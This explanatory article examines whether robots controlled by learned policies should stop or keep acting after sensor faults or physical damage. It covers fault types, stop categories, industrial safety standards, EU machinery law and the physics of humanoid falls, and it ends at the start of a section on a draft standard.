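# Should embodied AI keep acting after losing sensors or suffering physical damage?

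## What can a robot do when part of it fails?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts through a physical body, such as a robot arm, a legged robot, a drone or a driverless car. The body's parts wear out, jam, overheat and lose contact with one another, often while the machine is moving. Industrial machines have traditionally stopped when a fault occurred. Researchers in robotics and machine safety have not settled whether a machine run by a trained controller should also stop or keep acting with whatever still works. The answer depends on the body, the fault and who is nearby.

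Suppose a two-legged robot is carrying a box along a warehouse aisle while a worker sorts goods two metres away. The camera in the robot's head fails. A few seconds later, in mid-stride, the motor in its left knee loses power.

The scene is hypothetical, though only slightly ahead of practice. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* reports on the commercial work of Digit, the company's two-legged robot. A barrier separates Digit from human workers because such robots "are balancing all the time — which means they could fall", as company co-founder Jonathan Hurst said in an interview carried by Stacker. That barrier may not last, since Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports on a new model meant to work close to people. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*,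 describes this model dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

Hardware does fail in this kind of work. Figure, another maker of humanoids, reports in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* that the forearm was the top hardware failure point in more than 1,250 hours of running. The forearm held a circuit board that relayed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors, and Figure removed the board from its next model.

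### From sensor reading to motor command

A *policy*, or learned controller, is a trained function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into motor commands. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) describes one in full, for a 68 kg four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints. The policy receives 66 numbers fifty times a second: the trunk's turning rate, the direction of gravity, the angle of every joint, the position of the feet, the speed the operator has requested, the phase of the gait and the policy's own previous output. Much of this is *proprioception*, a robot's sensing of its own body. A second set of numbers gives the height of the ground around each foot. The network uses all of this, along with the two previous readings, to compute a target angle for each joint and a stepping frequency.

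A simple rule underneath the policy then converts each target into a torque:

torque = Kp × (target angle − measured angle) − Kd × joint speed

The first term pulls the joint towards its target and the second damps the movement. Gravina and colleagues set Kp to 300, so when a motionless knee is 0.1 radian (about six degrees) short of its target, the controller commands 30 newton-metres of torque. The leg moves, the sensors measure the new angles, and the cycle repeats twenty milliseconds later.

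The two faults in the warehouse disrupt this cycle at different points. Losing the camera removes or corrupts an input. The legs still respond correctly, but the policy computes their commands from wrong or incomplete information about the aisle and the worker. Losing the knee motor prevents the robot from carrying out a command. The policy still commands 30 newton-metres, but the motor delivers none, and the joint swings freely under the robot's weight. The next reading then contains a knee angle that the command would not have produced in a working leg. If the policy trained only on an undamaged body, the relation it learned between commands and movements no longer holds for that leg.

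Faults in proprioception disrupt both the policy and the torque rule, because both use the measured joint angle. A sensor that reads 0.1 radian too high shifts the computed torque by 30 newton-metres, even if the rest of the leg is working properly.

### Kinds of fault

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) takes its vocabulary largely from ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in cars. In that standard, a *fault* is an abnormal condition that can cause a part or system to fail, and a *failure* is the loss of intended behaviour that may follow. The distinction matters here because a robot with a fault can still work as intended if the fault has not led to a failure.

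| Faulty part | Example in the warehouse robot | What changes in the control loop |
|---|---|---|
| External sensor | The head camera dies, or a hanging strap covers it | Information about the aisle and the worker |
| Proprioception | The knee sensor reads too high | Both the policy's input and the torque rule |
| Actuator (a part that produces motion) | The knee motor loses power, or its gears jam | The effect of commands to that joint |
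| Structure | The shin bends, or the foot loses its sole | The effect of commands to the whole leg, with every motor healthy |
| Computer or communications | Images arrive late, or messages to the wrist go missing | Any of the above, sometimes several at once |

Faults also differ in form. A signal can be absent, frozen (an old value keeps arriving as if it were new), biased (wrong by a steady amount), noisy (wrong by an amount that keeps changing) or intermittent. Intermittent faults are hard to diagnose because the part may work perfectly when a technician tests it. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the first two forms in cameras to everyday causes. A hand in front of the lens or a lighting outage turns the image black, while a sensor or communication failure can leave the policy receiving the last frame repeatedly.

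Actuators have their own versions. *Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation* (2025), a paper on heavy wheeled machines, puts them into one formula:

actual signal = (1 − ε) × commanded signal + ε × stuck value

When ε is 0, the actuator is healthy. When ε is 1, the command has no effect, and the actuator either sticks at a fixed value or, if that value is zero, receives nothing. At values in between, the command only partly gets through. Work on legged robots concentrates on two similar faults, the locked joint and the joint without power, which need different compensation. A locked knee can sometimes still bear weight, whereas a powerless one folds.

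*Review on Fault Diagnosis and Fault-Tolerant Control Scheme for Robotic Manipulators* (2024) finds that research on robot arms has focused mostly on actuators, and it calls for more work on sensors. Boston Dynamics' *Faults*, written for developers who use the four-legged robot Spot, distinguishes hardware and software faults on the robot, faults in carrying out a command, and faults in attached equipment. Attached equipment can send the robot a regular "heartbeat", and the robot automatically raises a fault if the heartbeat stops. This check detects a device that has stopped working but misses one that sends wrong data while its heartbeat continues on time.

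### Why a wrong reading can be worse than none

On 22 May 2021 the helicopter Ingenuity made its sixth flight on Mars. It estimated its motion from an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, and corrected that estimate with a downward-facing camera that took 30 pictures a second. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* reports that about 54 seconds after take-off one image was lost, and every later image arrived with the wrong timestamp. The navigation software compared each picture with what the camera should have seen at the stated time, so it detected errors that did not exist and changed a sound estimate to fix them. The control system, which adjusted the rotors 500 times a second, responded to these false errors, and the helicopter swung back and forth, at times by more than 20 degrees.

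The helicopter landed safely, within about five metres of its target, partly because of its generous stability margins. The engineers had also designed the software, for unrelated reasons, to ignore the camera during the last phase of descent, and the swinging stopped once it did. For those few seconds, flying without the camera was better than relying on one with faulty timing. On a longer flight without the camera, small errors in the inertial estimate would accumulate and the helicopter would lose its way. Whether a robot should discard a faulty sensor therefore depends partly on how long it can operate without that sensor.

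Suh and colleagues made the same comparison on robot arms. They tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. For one model, π0.5, they disabled the wrist camera from the start of simulated tabletop tasks. The arm succeeded in 21.3% of attempts with a black image and in none with a frozen one. Success was low in both cases, but the side effects differed more. The arm displaced objects it had no reason to touch in 5.3% of attempts with the black image and 42.7% with the frozen one. Just after a freeze, the commands closely match normal ones because the image is still nearly right. As the image becomes outdated, the commands move further from what the situation requires, and no later image shows the result of the arm's movement.

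Whether a blacked-out or a frozen camera does more harm depends on when the fault occurs. When Suh and colleagues introduced the wrist-camera fault after the gripper had closed, blackout caused more dropped objects than freezing did, probably because an old picture of a gripper holding an object stays roughly accurate for as long as the grip lasts. Stale information does the most harm where the surroundings change fastest, so it is a serious problem for a robot walking near a moving worker.

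### The range of responses

Cutting power is the simplest response and doesn't depend on the policy. Flexiv's *Error Handling* describes how this works on a robot arm. A critical fault turns off the main drive power and engages the brakes on all joints, while a minor fault, such as an unreasonable user command, leaves the power on. An arm on a fixed base stays where it is after a shutdown, but a legged robot drops. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns developers about this and advises them to have Spot sit down before its motors switch off, where possible.

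In a controlled stop, the motors stay on while the machine comes to a halt, so it needs space to stop. Safety standards sort stops into numbered categories by what happens to the power. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, a manual for its RBQ robot, advises users to assume a stopping distance of up to about a metre on flat ground and more on slopes. In the warehouse, a metre is half the distance to the worker.

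A third possibility is to move to a resting posture. Spot sits, and Agility's new humanoid kneels. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate fallback controller to bring a humanoid to a stable stand with both feet on the ground. This manoeuvre can succeed from only some moments of a movement, and the paper studies which ones.

The robot can also continue in a *degraded mode*, meaning under tighter limits than usual. Cars have long had a "limp home" mode, which lets a driver finish a trip at reduced speed after an engine fault. The warehouse robot might walk slowly to the nearest wall with the box held low. It might even adapt its movements and resume the task. Gravina and colleagues cut the power to a rear knee of their four-legged robot, and it kept walking on flat ground. In simulation, their policy often responded to knee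 faults by switching to a three-legged gait, an option a two-legged robot doesn't have.

The robot can also ask a person for help. Spot displays its faults on the operator's tablet. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, built a work cell in which a humanoid stands still if it loses its radio link. After any stop, it may move again only when an operator has acknowledged the event. A robot can fall before a person responds, so asking works only alongside another response that keeps the robot stable in the meantime. Asking also costs money. At BMW, Figure counted every time a person had to pause or reset the robot, and aimed for zero per shift.

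The warehouse robot can use any of these options after the camera fault. The knee fault, which happens in mid-stride, rules out several of them. The robot may no longer be able to stop and stay standing, and it will certainly fall if its power is cut.

### Safe state, fail-safe and fail-operational

A *safe state* is a condition in which the machine poses an acceptably low risk and which it can hold without further action. Stolte and colleagues define it more broadly, as any state without unreasonable risk. The two definitions cover the same states for most machines, but not for a standing humanoid. Ding and colleagues at Siemens describe its balanced standstill as an "active safe state", which lasts only while the robot's balancing policy keeps working. Under the stricter definition, a humanoid is in a safe state when it is sitting with its motors off, but not when it has to keep balancing.

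A *fail-safe* system goes to a safe state after a fault and gives up its function, while a *fail-operational* system keeps performing its function. Stolte and colleagues found that many papers use these terms without defining them, and that some apply "fail-operational" to systems that keep working at reduced performance. In their own scheme, a system with a given combination of faults is fail-operational if it can stay in a safe state and still provide its function at least as well as a healthy system should. It is *fail-degraded* if it stays safe and provides its function but performs below that level, fail-safe if it stays safe but gives up its function, and *fail-unsafe* if it cannot stay safe.

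These labels apply to a particular combination of faults, so one machine can have several. The warehouse robot could be fail-operational if it loses one of its four cameras, fail-safe if it loses all four while standing, and fail-unsafe if a knee gives out in mid-stride. The labels also depend on whether they describe a part or the whole machine. In a car with two steering motors, a faulty motor can go limp, which is fail-safe for that motor and lets the other keep steering the car.

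### Stop or carry on

One side of the main disagreement holds that an impaired robot should abandon its task because its judgement may no longer be reliable. The sensor readings it steers by are often the same ones it needs to judge whether continuing is safe. Damage also takes the robot outside the conditions in which its makers tested it. Even if it finishes the task, that is little proof that it acted safely. When Suh and colleagues blacked out the scene camera of a real robot arm, it still put a block into a bowl in nine trials out of ten, but in two of those nine it also touched something it should not have. Stopping at the first failure can also make a later one less dangerous. If the warehouse robot had knelt when its camera failed, it would already have been on the ground when its knee lost power.

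The other side replies that stopping can also harm people. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, which presents the case of Fort Robotics, a safety company with a commercial interest in the question, argues that a humanoid falling after a power cut may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. The Mars helicopter Ingenuity could not have shut down in mid-air without crashing. A rescue robot that stops in a collapsed tunnel may be lost and may block the way for the next one. A care robot that goes limp while lifting someone out of bed leaves that person without the support they depend on.

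The two sides disagree less once they distinguish giving up the task from giving up control. A robot can stop delivering boxes and keep balancing, and few on either side would object. They disagree over how much a damaged robot may do on its way to rest, and whether it may ever resume the original job without a person's consent. The case for stopping is strongest where the robot can easily reach a resting posture and someone can come to fetch it. It is weakest when the robot is in the air, on a staircase, or holding a patient. In principle, one would compare the risk of harm from stopping with the risk from carrying on. For humanoids, half of the information needed for that comparison is missing. Ding and colleagues could cite hourly rates of dangerous failure for the kinds of safety equipment around the robot, but had no such figure for the robot's own balancing response.

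### Three aims that pull apart

Protecting people, protecting the robot and finishing the task often require the same action, such as staying upright, so these goals are easy to confuse. In the warehouse example, they conflict. Dropping the box frees the robot's arms for balance and may save the robot, but the box can land on the worker's foot. Twisting to fall away from the worker protects the worker but may wreck an expensive robot. Holding the box and continuing forward helps the delivery but does little to protect the worker or the robot.

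Research measures tend to combine the aims or cover only one of them. "Harm" in ISO 26262 means injury to people and excludes damage to property, so a fall that destroys the robot in an empty aisle does not count. Sun and colleagues count a fall, a forbidden collision and a joint pushed past its limit as failed stops, although the last mainly endangers the robot. Gravina and colleagues score their policy on how closely it follows the commanded speed and how long it survives after the fault. These measures suit a machine crossing rough ground alone, but they would not penalize a robot for stepping on someone to stay upright.

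## What do industrial safety standards require when a machine fails?

Industrial safety standards put protecting people ahead of saving the machine or finishing the job, and they rely mostly on stopping the machine. Accidents with early factory robots help explain why. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts the death of Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979. The automated inventory system had a problem, so Williams climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand. The rack's one-ton transfer vehicles were still running, and the arm of one crushed him from behind. Two years later, Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, was trying to fix a robot arm. Opening the safety fence would have cut the arm's power, but he climbed over it and accidentally set the arm moving. He died, and his colleagues did not know how to switch the arm off.

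In both cases a breakdown brought the victim within reach of the machine. People approach faulty equipment to inspect, clear or repair it, so a machine that keeps moving after a fault is likely to have someone beside it. The accidents show that a partial fault can kill even when the parts still moving work as designed, though they don't show that stopping is always safest.

Engineers have other reasons to prefer a stop. It removes the energy that causes harm, and it works for hundreds of different faults, so the machine doesn't need to diagnose the fault first. A stop circuit also has few parts, which engineers can analyse and test separately from the software that runs the job. This is a large advantage when that software is a trained policy, because nobody can list everything a neural network might command, but a relay that cuts power to the motors works whatever the command. Finally, failing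 to stop can kill someone, which is far worse than losing some production to a needless stop. As long as that is true, it makes sense to stop when in doubt.

### Three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. Suppose a robot arm is swinging a metal part across a bench when it receives a stop command.

In a *category 0* stop, the control system cuts power to the motors at once. On most arms, electricity holds the joint brakes open against springs, so losing power applies them. Each joint then brakes as hard as it can. The arm can leave its programmed path during the stop, according to the *Glossary* in the manual from Universal Robots, an arm maker. If the elbow stops before the shoulder does, the metal part may swing through a space the programmer meant to keep clear.

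In a *category 1* stop, the motors stay powered and slow the arm along its programmed path. Once the arm is still, the control system cuts the power and the brakes hold the joints.

A *category 2* stop begins in the same way, but the power stays on after the arm has come to rest, so the motors can hold it in place and it can resume work quickly. Because a fault could still drive a powered motor, the safety-related part of the control system must check that the arm doesn't move.

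A category 1 stop looks better than a category 0 stop in almost every respect, except that it works only if the joint sensors, motors and controller can still bring the arm to a stop along its path. Universal Robots therefore uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related parts of the control system have a fault. In either case, the controller that would manage a gentler stop may be unreliable, so the stop should depend on it less. Flexiv follows similar reasoning in cutting the power only for critical faults.

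### Emergency, protective and normal stops

The categories describe how a machine stops. Safety engineers also classify stops by what triggers them. A person triggers an *emergency stop*, usually with a red button. A safeguard or an internal check triggers a *protective stop*, for example when a light curtain detects someone's arm. A *normal stop* halts the machine in routine operation, such as at the end of a shift.

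All three appear in ISO 10218, the two-part standard for industrial robots, which ISO revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including its tool, workpieces and guards. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the committees that work on robot safety, explains that the new edition includes a normal stop because workers had been misusing the emergency stop for everyday halts. A normal stop should bring the robot to rest without, for instance, dropping what it holds.

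ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows them to be category 0 or 1 but not category 2, so an emergency stop always ends with the power off. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027, also sets legal requirements for emergency stops. They must be available at all times and in every operating mode, and no mode may override them. More generally, stop controls must take priority over start controls.

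After a worker presses the emergency stop button, the stop command must persist until someone deliberately releases the button. Releasing it may permit a restart but must not trigger one. Otherwise, the person releasing the button could set the robot moving while a colleague is still inside its cell.

The rule for other stoppages is looser. Restarting a machine still generally requires a deliberate human action, but a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if that creates no hazardous situation. A robot that pauses because its camera briefly cuts out could, in principle, resume on its own. Its maker would have to show that resuming is safe, which is difficult when the fault is intermittent and can come back a second later.

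European law also requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Stopping even a bolted-down arm can be dangerous. If the arm has pinned someone's hand against a table, locking its brakes keeps the hand pinned. Where necessary, the emergency stop must therefore trigger or allow certain protective movements, such as opening a pair of rollers that has caught a sleeve. A machine doesn't need an emergency stop if the device would not lessen the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time.

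### How often may a stop fail?

ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, grades the reliability of safety functions, such as a stop function, in five *performance levels*, from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous in this sense if the safety function would no longer work when needed, so a robot that stops for no reason has failed, but not dangerously.

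| Performance level | Probability of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| b | 3 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| c | 1 in 1,000,000 to 3 in 1,000,000 |
| d | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| e | 1 in 100,000,000 to 1 in 10,000,000 |

A company with 1,000 robots, each running 6,000 hours a year, has six million robot-hours of operation a year. If the robots' protective stops only just meet level d, the company should expect about six dangerous failures of that function a year. Most would injure nobody, because a failure can injure someone only if they need the stop before a technician finds the fault.

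The previous edition of ISO 10218 required level d for all safety functions. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition lists almost every conceivable safety function in an annex and gives each a default level. The default is level d for a protective stop and for the function that limits a robot to its reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres per second, but only level c for an emergency stop. The lower level for emergency stops makes sense because the Machinery Regulation treats them as a backup to other safeguards, whereas a protective stop has to work when nobody has noticed the danger.

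Designers may depart from a default if they carry out a fuller risk assessment. The new edition also creates a class for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and their controls usually need only level b. The required reliability therefore depends on how much harm a failure could do rather than on how sophisticated the robot is.

#### Why safety circuits have two channels

No single ordinary switch or processor reliably achieves the higher levels, so designers commonly use two. An emergency stop button might have two contacts, each wired to its own processor, and each processor might control its own relay in the motors' power supply. Either relay can cut the power alone. If the two channels disagree, the system treats the disagreement as a fault and stops the robot. Universal Robots describes this kind of design as a "Category 3" architecture, in which a single fault cannot disable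 the safety function. (The name has nothing to do with stop categories.)

The benefit of a second channel can be estimated roughly. If each channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours on average, and neither is checked during a year of 6,000 running hours, each has about a 6% chance of failing that year. The chance that both fail is about 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.36%. Averaged over those 6,000 hours, that is about 6 in 10 million per hour, which is within the range for level d. One channel alone would be at the boundary between levels a and b.

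If the channels instead check each other every hour and stop the robot as soon as one fails, both would have to fail within the same hour, which has a chance of about 1 in 10 billion. This is why ISO 13849 includes *diagnostic coverage*, a measure of how well a system detects its own dangerous failures, along with the number of channels and the expected life of their parts.

The arithmetic holds only if the channels fail independently. If 2% of failures come from a shared cause, such as overheating or a programming error in both, the combined rate rises to at least 2 in 10 million per hour, however often the channels check each other. The problem is more serious for learned controllers, because two copies of the same policy that receive the same frozen image will compute the same wrong command, and comparing their outputs won't reveal the error.

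This redundancy also causes more needless stops, because either channel can trigger one. The tradeoff is worthwhile for a factory arm, since the arm loses only some working time.

### Stopping time and distance

A perfectly reliable stop can still come too late. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, turns the time a machine needs to stop into a distance that people must keep from it. In simplified form:

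S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance between the hazard and the point where a safeguard detects a person. K is how fast the person approaches, and 1.6 metres per second represents a brisk walk. T is the time from detection to standstill, including the delay in the sensor and the controller. C is an allowance for how far someone can reach towards the hazard before the safeguard detects them.

If the robot takes 0.5 seconds to stop, K × T is 1.6 × 0.5, or 0.8 metres. If the allowance C is 0.2 metres, the safeguard has to detect people at least one metre from the hazard. Each extra tenth of a second of stopping time adds 16 centimetres, so a robot that takes one second to stop needs 1.8 metres.

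A worn brake or a heavier load lengthens T in the formula, but the light curtain's position doesn't change. If the curtain was positioned for an arm that stops in 0.5 seconds and the arm now needs 0.7, it will still be moving when a person who walks straight through the curtain reaches it. ISO 10218-1 therefore includes functions that limit stopping time and distance, and a mandatory annex on measuring them.

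This simplified calculation assumes that the hazard stays still while the person walks towards it, but the robot in the warehouse aisle is walking too. In half a second, the worker two metres away could cover 0.8 metres. If the robot needed the full metre that Rainbow Robotics tells users to allow for stopping, the gap between them would shrink to 0.2 metres, without allowing for an outstretched arm or a box. A robot that detects people late or brakes slowly may therefore need to slow down well before anyone is close.

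### The position in European law

ISO standards are voluntary, but the European Union gives some of them legal weight. When the European Commission publishes a standard's reference in the Official Journal, the standard becomes *harmonised*. A machine that follows it is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave this status to both parts of ISO 10218:2025 and to the 2024 edition of ISO 13855. The Commission adopted the decision on 4 September 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. But the decision was made under the old Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation replaces on 20 January 2027. It also repeals the whole list of harmonised standards from that day, so the robot standards must be on a new list to keep their legal effect. IBF Solutions reports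 that the Commission was preparing this list, which was due to be published before the end of 2026 and should contain the vast majority of the standards on the old one.

#### Faults in the control system

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, "a fault in the hardware or the logic of the control system" must not lead to a hazardous situation, and neither must errors in the control logic or an interrupted power supply or network connection. The machine need not stop after every fault, but no moving part or object it is holding may fall, and nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once it has received a stop command. Protective devices must either remain fully effective or give a stop command.

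That last requirement comes close to a rule for damaged robots. If a robot detects people with a camera and the camera fails, the protection is no longer fully effective, so the robot has to stop unless something else protects people just as well. If the failed part is a knee motor that has nothing to do with detecting people, the maker may let the robot continue, provided the maker can show that doing so creates no hazard.

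Mobile machines have further rules. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control or if the machine detects a fault in a safety-related part. An autonomous machine must, where relevant, have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor it remotely. The supervisor may use this function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. Moving a damaged robot to the nearest wall would fit the last of these uses, but finishing its delivery would be hard to justify as a move to safety.

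The regulation also allows for cases where the state of the art may not let a manufacturer meet every objective in full. The machine must then come as close as possible. This gives makers of new kinds of robots some leeway, though they have to argue with the authorities about how much.

#### Self-evolving behaviour

For machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", the regulation adds requirements relevant to robots that adapt to damage. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it available for a year. The regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules, including changes the machine makes while learning, if they could lead to a hazardous situation.

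A robot whose policy produces a new three-legged gait after it loses a knee could meet these requirements, but only if its maker had set limits on that gait in advance and shown that the robot stays within them. An open-ended search for any movement that still works would be much harder to justify.

It is less clear which policies count as self-evolving, a term the regulation's definitions do not include. A controller that keeps learning during operation clearly qualifies. Many walking policies learn in simulation and then run with fixed network weights, and it is debatable whether those qualify. The answer affects cost as well as design, because an independent body must assess machine-learning systems that have self-evolving behaviour and perform a safety function.

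These requirements may still grow. An amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the Machinery Regulation alone will now govern high-risk AI in machinery, instead of the general AI Act. The Commission is to write the corresponding health and safety requirements.

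### Machines that stay put without power

Cutting the power protects people only if the machine then stays where it is. The machines that shaped these standards could be expected to do so. *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO 10218-1) defines an industrial robot as a manipulator that is either fixed in place or fixed to a mobile platform. It excludes hazards from the platform's own movement and is written for workplaces that the public cannot enter. An arm bolted to the floor stays upright after a category 0 stop, and its brakes keep it from sagging. A wheeled platform rolls to a halt and stays there.

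The European Union's Machinery Regulation covers a wider range of machines but similarly starts by requiring that they be stable enough not to overturn or fall. If a machine's shape does not make it stable, the manufacturer must provide a way to anchor it, but a two-legged robot cannot do its work while anchored to the floor.

A humanoid that stops walking and stands still with its motors on is in something like a category 2 stop. If a robot arm starts to move during such a stop, the safety system can cut the power and let the brakes hold it. Cutting the power to a swaying humanoid makes it fall, so its balancing policy has to hold it in place, as bolts and brakes do for the arm. ISO is drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that stay upright only through active control.

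## When is stopping itself dangerous?

Cutting the power doesn't make a standing two-legged robot safe, because it collapses or topples within a second or two. To stop safely, it first has to kneel or make some similar movement, which requires working motors and sensors. A flying drone likewise has to land before it shuts down, and it can fall from a greater height. The danger of a shutdown depends on how much energy the machine releases as it falls and on who is within reach.

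### How hard a robot falls

Take a humanoid that weighs 65 kg and stands 1.75 metres tall, with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor. The weight is typical. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, report an average of 66 kg for current models. Their study is the work of the Humanoid Study Group of the IEEE, an engineers' association. If the robot's centre of mass drops all the way to the floor, the fall releases:

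energy = mass × gravity × height = 65 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 574 joules

A 20 kg sack dropped from almost three metres releases about as much energy. None of this energy comes from the battery, so cutting the power does not remove it.

To estimate how fast the head hits the floor, treat the robot as a uniform rigid rod hinged at the feet. As the rod falls, its centre drops by half its length L, and the energy this releases turns into rotation. Setting the two equal gives the speed of the upper end:

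head speed = √(3 × gravity × L) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.75) ≈ 7.2 metres per second

Mass cancels out of the calculation, so a lighter robot of the same height would hit the floor just as fast, though with less energy. An object dropped from 1.75 metres lands at only 5.9 metres per second. The robot's head lands faster because the rigid body it is attached to pulls it down during the last part of the fall. The head is then moving almost 30 times as fast as an industrial robot at its reduced speed.

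Unlike a rod, a real robot has knees that usually fold, so it may slump instead of swinging down at full length, and friction in its gears absorbs some of the energy. Its feet can also slip. Its body has thickness, and if its centre of mass comes to rest 10 centimetres above the floor, the fall releases about a ninth less energy. Carrying a load makes the fall worse. A 15 kg box held one metre up adds almost 150 joules. The injury depends on which part of the robot hits which part of the person, and on whether the person is against the floor. Prather and Keller found that all but two of the makers they surveyed cover their humanoids in metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic.

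The fall also takes little time. If the rod starts at rest, leaning five degrees, it reaches the floor in about 1.25 seconds. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers two metres in that time. To avoid being hit, a person walking toward the robot without noticing the fall would have to be about 3.75 metres away when it began (two metres of walking plus the robot's 1.75-metre length), but the worker in the warehouse aisle is two metres away.

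### Why locking the joints may not help

A humanoid could have joint brakes like those of a robot arm, but with every joint locked, it stays upright only if its centre of mass is above its *support polygon*, the area enclosed by its points of contact with the ground. When both feet are down, this is roughly the area covered by the feet and the gap between them. During a step, it shrinks to the area under one foot, and the centre of mass is often outside it. The robot is then in effect falling towards where its other foot will land, and if its joints lock before the foot arrives, it keeps falling.

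Momentum can tip the robot over even when its centre of mass is above its feet. Suppose the joints lock when the centre of mass is 0.9 metres high and 12 centimetres behind the toes. The centre of mass has to rise only 8 millimetres for the robot to topple over its toes. If all the robot's mass were at that point, a slow walking speed of 0.4 metres per second would be enough. Prather and Keller conclude that, in general, engineers must assume a locked pose is unstable.

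Four-legged robots are less likely than two-legged ones to fall when they stop. With all four feet on the ground, they have a large support polygon and usually a low body, so a robot that locks its legs while standing will normally stay up. A robot on a wide wheeled base is safer still. According to Claims Journal, legged humanoids near people are a bigger safety risk than similar machines on wheels. Many warehouses have flat floors, so buyers there can avoid much of the problem by choosing wheels.

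### Where the existing standards fall short

Prather and Keller reviewed the safety standards for particular kinds of robot and found that almost all implicitly assume the base is fixed or stable by itself. The one exception they identify is R15.08-1, an American standard for industrial mobile robots, which doesn't specify how a robot must move. It requires robots to operate stably while travelling, but the only cause of tipping it considers is a load that is too heavy or too far out. ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, refers designers to stability tests for wheelchairs.

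Safety standards commonly require that a stop introduce no new hazards. A humanoid stopping in mid-stride may need to take another step, swing an arm for balance or drop into a crouch, and any of these movements could hit someone. Engineers therefore have to weigh the risk of those movements against the risk of the fall they prevent. Prather and Keller argue that designers can't eliminate the hazard of an actively balanced machine losing its balance, and can only reduce the risk and judge what remains.

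Their other main finding is that an hourly failure rate, which the performance levels use to grade reliability, is poorly suited to balance. It works for a relay, which wears out or breaks at a fairly steady rate. Whether a robot keeps its balance depends on what it is doing, what it is carrying, the floor and whether anything has pushed it. A robot can also fall with every part in working order if it is pushed too hard.

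A humanoid can fall much more often than its stop circuit fails. Suppose the circuit that orders it to kneel just meets performance level d, with one dangerous failure per million hours. If the robot receives a stop command every ten hours on average and kneels successfully 999 times out of 1,000, it falls about once every 10,000 hours, a hundred times as often as the circuit fails. At a site with ramps, where the same robot kneels successfully 99 times out of 100, it falls about once every 1,000 hours. No single hourly rate can describe how often the robot falls, because the rate depends on where it works.

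Car engineers already use one standard, ISO 26262, to analyse faults and another, ISO 21448, for systems that work as designed but whose design is not good enough for the situation. Prather and Keller want humanoid makers to take a similar approach, with stability measures and test methods that no published standard yet includes.

### Five levels of response

The same study offers a scale for what a robot does after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. The scale is an example for future standards committees to work from, and manufacturers don't have to follow it.

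| Level | What the robot does | What must still work after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to all components at once | Only the power switch |
| 1 | Applies brakes to take energy out of its movement | The brakes |
| 2 | Curls up to make itself smaller and cover its dangerous surfaces, whatever is around it | Motors, joint sensors and their control |
| 3 | Observes its surroundings, then plans and carries out a move to a safe state | All of the above, plus external sensors and planning |
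| 4 | Always moves in such a way that a failure or power loss would not endanger anyone nearby | Nothing, if it has kept to the rule |

The first two columns follow Prather and Keller, and the third is an inference from them. Sub-level 3-1 describes a robot that keeps enough power in its joints to complete the level 3 response after its main power source fails.

A robot's grade is the highest level it can reach, which may be misleading after damage. The warehouse robot might earn level 3 because, when undamaged, it can use its camera to find a clear patch of floor and kneel there. If the camera fails, it can manage level 2 at best. If a knee motor fails as well, it may be unable to curl up under control, leaving it with only its brakes. A buyer would need to know the robot's level under each likely fault as well as its highest level.

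Level 4 restricts the robot before anything has gone wrong. It might lean slightly away from a worker, so that if it collapsed it would fall the other way. It could not walk briskly towards someone, because its momentum would carry it forwards if it fell. Prather and Keller sketch a related rule in which the robot stands almost still, with both feet down, whenever a person enters a zone around it. The zone's radius could equal the robot's height, with the shape adjusted for the robot's speed.

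This protection limits the work a robot can do. A robot between two people may have no safe direction to fall in, and a robot that hands objects to people has to come within falling distance of them. The protection also depends on detecting people reliably during normal operation. If the robot's camera freezes and keeps showing an empty aisle, the robot may lean towards a worker instead of away.

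### The standard for balancing robots

The draft standard ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers balancing robots with any number of legs, wheels or arms, not just humanoids.

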